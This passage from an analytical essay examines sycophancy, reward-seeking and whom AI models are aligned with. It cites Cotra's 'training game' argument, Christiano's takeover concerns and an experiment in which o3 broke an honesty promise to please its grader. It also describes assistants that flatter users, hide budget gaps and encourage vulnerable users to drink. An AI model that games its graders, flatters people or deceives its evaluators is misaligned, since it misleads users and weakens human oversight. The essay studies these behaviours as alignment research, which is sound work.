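Flattery is the hardest of the five to judge, because it depends on what the user was asking for. Praising the owner's plan gave her what she wanted if she was after a pep talk, but it went against her intention if she wanted to know whether the plan was ready for the bank, even if she enjoyed the praise. Her click is the same in both cases. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments who called the flattering model objective seem to have thought they were getting an impartial opinion, so their enjoyment is weak evidence that they wanted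 flattery.

A model with the warmer tone can do exactly what its developer intends and still serve some users badly. Many people may go on liking the tone, and it would serve them well. But some of Kirk and colleagues' participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, so their return visits are a poor guide to what they would choose on reflection. Gabriel mentions addiction and an extreme preference for immediate rewards as reasons people's choices can harm them.

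Meta's badly timed goodbyes helped neither the people who weren't leaving nor Meta's researchers, who wanted hearts only as a sign of satisfaction. A heart shows only that a person liked something about the exchange, so the increase in hearts doesn't show that people wanted the goodbyes. Gabriel describes the general problem that many different aims fit any observed behaviour equally well.

In Williams and colleagues' simulation, every user got the answers they rewarded, so by the click standard the model was aligned with all of them, including those in the vulnerable minority whom it encouraged to drink. This seems a better reason to reject the standard than to accept the model. Using users' informed preferences instead wouldn't be enough either. A user who wants encouragement to steal might still want it when fully informed, and the person he steals from never rated the conversation.

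### Sharing a blind spot and exploiting it

Two human advisers could both leave a business owner too optimistic. One shares her hopes for first-year sales. The other has worked out that the sales figures are wrong and has noticed that she never reads past the first page, so he puts the bad news on page four. She likes both reports. The hopeful adviser would change his advice if he saw more accurate figures, but the other has already seen them and benefits from her not reading page four.

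A model shares a party's short-sightedness when it pursues what that party wants, even if those wants reflect a short horizon or mistaken assumptions. It exploits the short-sightedness when it wins approval because the party misjudges what serves its own aim. Exploitation therefore stops working when the party learns enough, as it did in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop once customers found out what they had bought.

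Another sign is whether the mistakes depend on what the model knows, as honest mistakes should, or on what the judge can check, which would suggest exploitation. A researcher could give an assistant the same business plan, with a gap in its budget, once from a user who says she is an accountant and once from a user who says spreadsheets confuse her. If the assistant mentions the gap only to the accountant, ignorance can't explain the omission. The assistant might be simplifying for the other user, but a gap in the budget is too important to leave out for that reason.

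None of this has to be deliberate. Some orchids attract male bees by resembling females, without any understanding of bees. Similarly, training on fallible labels reinforces whatever raters approve, and a model may learn to sound certain without representing a rater at all. The invented quotations in Wen and colleagues' experiment could have arisen this way, since the reward model didn't have the story to check them against.

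The difference matters when a developer tries to repair the model. More accurate labels should weaken a habit, because they stop rewarding the old behaviour. But if the model keeps track of its judges, the same labels may only teach it that the judges have changed.

### Two aims that fit the same labels

Suppose one model's behaviour consistently steers towards what the rater wants, and another's towards his approval. The two models give the same answers whenever the rater approves of what he wants.

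Suppose this happens on 95 of every 100 prompts, and the rater approves 90% of each model's answers to them. On the other five, the owner asks for a sales forecast that her figures can't support. The rater approves an invented forecast 80% of the time, but an honest answer only 60% of the time because it looks evasive. Overall, he approves 88.5% of answers from the model that follows his wish and 89.5% from the model that follows his approval, so training slightly favours the second model.

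The company might respond by hiring accountants, who approve the invented forecast only 10% of the time but otherwise judge as the rater did. The approval-following model now also gives the honest answer, so both models score 88.5%. This is better behaviour, but the company can no longer tell the two models apart by their scores.

Cotra (2022) develops this argument in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* for a much more capable model that understands how people train it. She expects such a model to "play the training game", which means looking as good as possible to its evaluators and knowingly disregarding their intent when that earns more reward. She writes that if the Catholic Church had trained a model in the 1400s, a model that worked out that the Earth orbits the Sun would have scored better by hiding it. More thoughtful raters would change which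 behavior scores well, but they have blind spots too, so honesty could at best earn as much reward as playing the training game.

Cotra concludes that this path would probably lead to AI systems taking over, but her conclusion rests on assumptions that she adopts as a starting point and does not claim are true, such as that the developer takes only basic precautions. She also says that white lies told to evaluators in a laboratory would not be catastrophic by themselves, but she worries about what the same strategy might lead to once models have real power. Some people have suggested to her that training may favour honesty because honesty is simpler to learn. She thinks it is risky to expect a training process powerful enough to produce such a model to end up with the lower-scoring strategy.

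Christiano had described related failures in *What failure looks like* (2019). The essay contrasts goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading someone, with goals that are hard to measure, such as helping them find out what is true. Trial and error works well for persuasion because one can see whether the person was persuaded, so machine learning should widen the gap between how well we can achieve the two kinds of goal. A separate danger is that training may produce systems that seek influence, which would also score well because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Christiano warns that there is no "clean line" between a proxy that breaks down and a system that was never pursuing the proxy.

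*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the failure involving easily measured goals is likely enough to worry about, though its author considers none of its three objections decisive. Chatbots trained on approval offer a small test of the disagreement. When Meta rewarded hearts, hearts rose and estimated helpfulness fell, as Christiano's argument would predict. OpenAI noticed flattery in a GPT-4o update and withdrew it within days, which may encourage the sceptics. But Christiano expected people to solve such problems for a while by recognising them and improving the proxies. He worried mainly about a later stage, when the systems are too complex for people to do this.

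He also finds reason for hope in how gradually training changes a model, since it might learn roughly the right aims before it is sophisticated enough to pursue influence by giving its graders what they want. It is therefore important to know whether a model takes more account of its graders as training proceeds.

### Would the party endorse the behaviour once it was explained?

One way to find out whether a model reflects someone's wishes is to describe its behaviour to that person, explain why it earns approval and ask whether it should continue. For example, one could tell the owner that the assistant noticed the hole in her budget but left it out because people in her position click on praise. The assistant was faithful to her if she says she would rather not have known before the meeting, but not if she is angry.

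The hurried rater would presumably withdraw his approval once he saw the error. Meta and its users would be unlikely to defend the goodbyes. The company that wanted a warmer tone would endorse that tone, but it cannot answer for its users, who would have to be asked separately. Simulated users have no considered preferences to consult, but few real people would be glad to learn that an assistant encouraged their drinking because they seemed gullible.

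Companies can also come to disagree with their own decisions. OpenAI later said that launching the GPT-4o update was the wrong decision. By that judgment, the flattery was misaligned with the company, even though the company had chosen the weights that encouraged it.

The wording of the explanation can easily skew the test. People may respond differently to "the assistant supports you emotionally" and "the assistant tells you what you want to hear", even if both describe the same answer. The assistant shouldn't write the explanation itself, since it could choose the wording that wins approval. It may also have changed what the person wants, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories, so it would be safer to ask people before they use the assistant, or to ask similar people who never have.

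Endorsement also doesn't make the behaviour good. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that a person can be fully informed, reason perfectly well and still want to harm himself or others.

### Does the model continue when approval and the wish diverge?

Endorsement concerns what the party wants. To learn whether the model is following those wishes or the party's approval, a researcher has to test cases where the two differ and see which one the behaviour matches.

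In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with several saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, invented sets of documents and trained copies of a model on them to change what it believed. In one set, the grader that scores the model's work rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

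A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. It followed the grader rather than the leadership. An earlier version broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 as training went on. This weakens the hope that a model will keep roughly the right aims once it has learned them, at least in a run like this one.

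The researchers also used harmless coding style choices, such as the type of quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two parties other than the grader, the model's behaviour changed much less during training, so it had not simply become more responsive to anything it read in the documents.

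These results concern automated grading of programming and similar tasks, so they don't show that chatbots flatter people in order to please raters. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something that can vary with the situation. In ordinary conversation, a model may rely on simple habits that satisfy users, and it may reason about its grader only in tasks that resemble its training.

A similar experiment could test flattery. Researchers would train one copy of an assistant on invented documents in which raters reward praise while business owners want criticism, and another copy on documents in which the reverse is true. They would then give both copies the same flawed plan.

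| What drives the model | Raters reward praise, owners want criticism | Raters reward criticism, owners want praise |
|---|---|---|
| The owners' wishes | Criticises | Praises |
| The raters' approval | Praises | Criticises |
| A habit of praising | Praises | Praises |

The last row matters because a model that flatters out of habit would look like an approval-seeker in the first condition, and only the second condition distinguishes the two.

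A capable model may realise that it is being tested, which is one reason Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the model instead of stating them in the prompt. This doesn't always work. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Such a model passes the test by seeking graders' approval, which should make it fail. The researchers say they picked their transcripts by hand, so these show that gaming can happen but not how often.

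Passing would also leave open whether owners would want the praise if it led them to lose their savings. An assistant that praises a hopeless plan because owners want praise is following their wishes, but it may also be helping them toward that loss. Finding out whether they would want this requires going back and asking them.

### Does "aligned with someone" mean anything?

A critic may object that the word "alignment" becomes empty if we always have to say whom an assistant is aligned with, because a company could then defend any behaviour by finding somebody who liked it.

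But a claim that uses a relative word can still be false. "To the left" means nothing until we know where the speaker is standing, yet people use it to give directions. By any reasonable standard, Meta's chatbot was not aligned with its users when it said goodbye to people who weren't leaving. Højmark and colleagues' comparison between the grader and OpenAI's leadership makes sense only if the researchers could tell whose preference each answer followed.

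*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that the question becomes more precise when it names the party the system is supposed to be aligned with. The paper asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up in exchange. It separates three sources of misalignment: a badly specified objective, a lack of information about what the system is doing, and disagreement among the people it affects. Fixing one does not fix the others. For example, a company could measure return visits perfectly and publish everything about its model, and the model might still serve the company against its users' interests.

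The critic is right that a company that chooses the party and the standard after seeing the behaviour can nearly always find a pair that makes the behaviour look good. It should choose both beforehand, as a researcher states a hypothesis before collecting data. OpenAI's published rules come close to this, because they discouraged sycophancy before the April 2025 update and outsiders could hold the company to them.

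Saying whom an AI system is aligned with does not show that this party should get what it wants. In the discussion below his essay, Christiano classed AI-powered mass manipulation as a problem separate from intent alignment. An AI system that manipulates the public may be doing what its operator wants. We can call it aligned with the operator and still object to it, and the objection is clearer when we don't pretend that the system malfunctioned.

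### Isn't the developer responsible anyway?

Someone might also argue that distinguishing these causes misses the point, because the developer sets the weights, runs the tests and releases the model, and is therefore responsible no matter who supplied the bad judgments.

Much of this is right. Shapira and colleagues observe that removing people's biases at the source is often infeasible, and they designed their penalty on agreement to work wherever the bias came from. A developer that can reduce a known harm doesn't have to identify who caused it before acting, and it can't excuse a harm it could have detected by blaming whoever introduced it.

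The restaurant still needs to know whether the van or its own refrigerator spoiled the fish, or it may replace the wrong one. Similarly, a company that blames hurried raters for its assistant's flattery may pay for longer deadlines when the real cause was the weight that training gave to users' clicks.

Responsibility also depends on what a party knew and could have changed. OpenAI has less excuse for overweighting clicks now than it had before April 2025. A contract rater who loses his fee for going over time has little control over how carefully he reads, and a user can't see what her thumbs-up will teach the model. Both still bear some responsibility. One contractor admitted to choosing answers at random, and the owner, who asked for more agreeable advice, is responsible for what she does with it.

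A developer can be responsible for harm even when its model does exactly what it wanted. If a company makes its assistant warmer to bring people back, and some of them become dependent on it, the model has done what the company intended. Calling the result "misalignment" without saying that the model is misaligned with its users would make a business decision sound like a technical fault. LaCroix makes a related point, treating alignment as a matter of governance because someone has to decide who sets a system's objectives, how to evaluate it and how the people it affects can contest the result. The developer now makes nearly all of those decisions, while the user with the business plan can complain, change her settings or leave.
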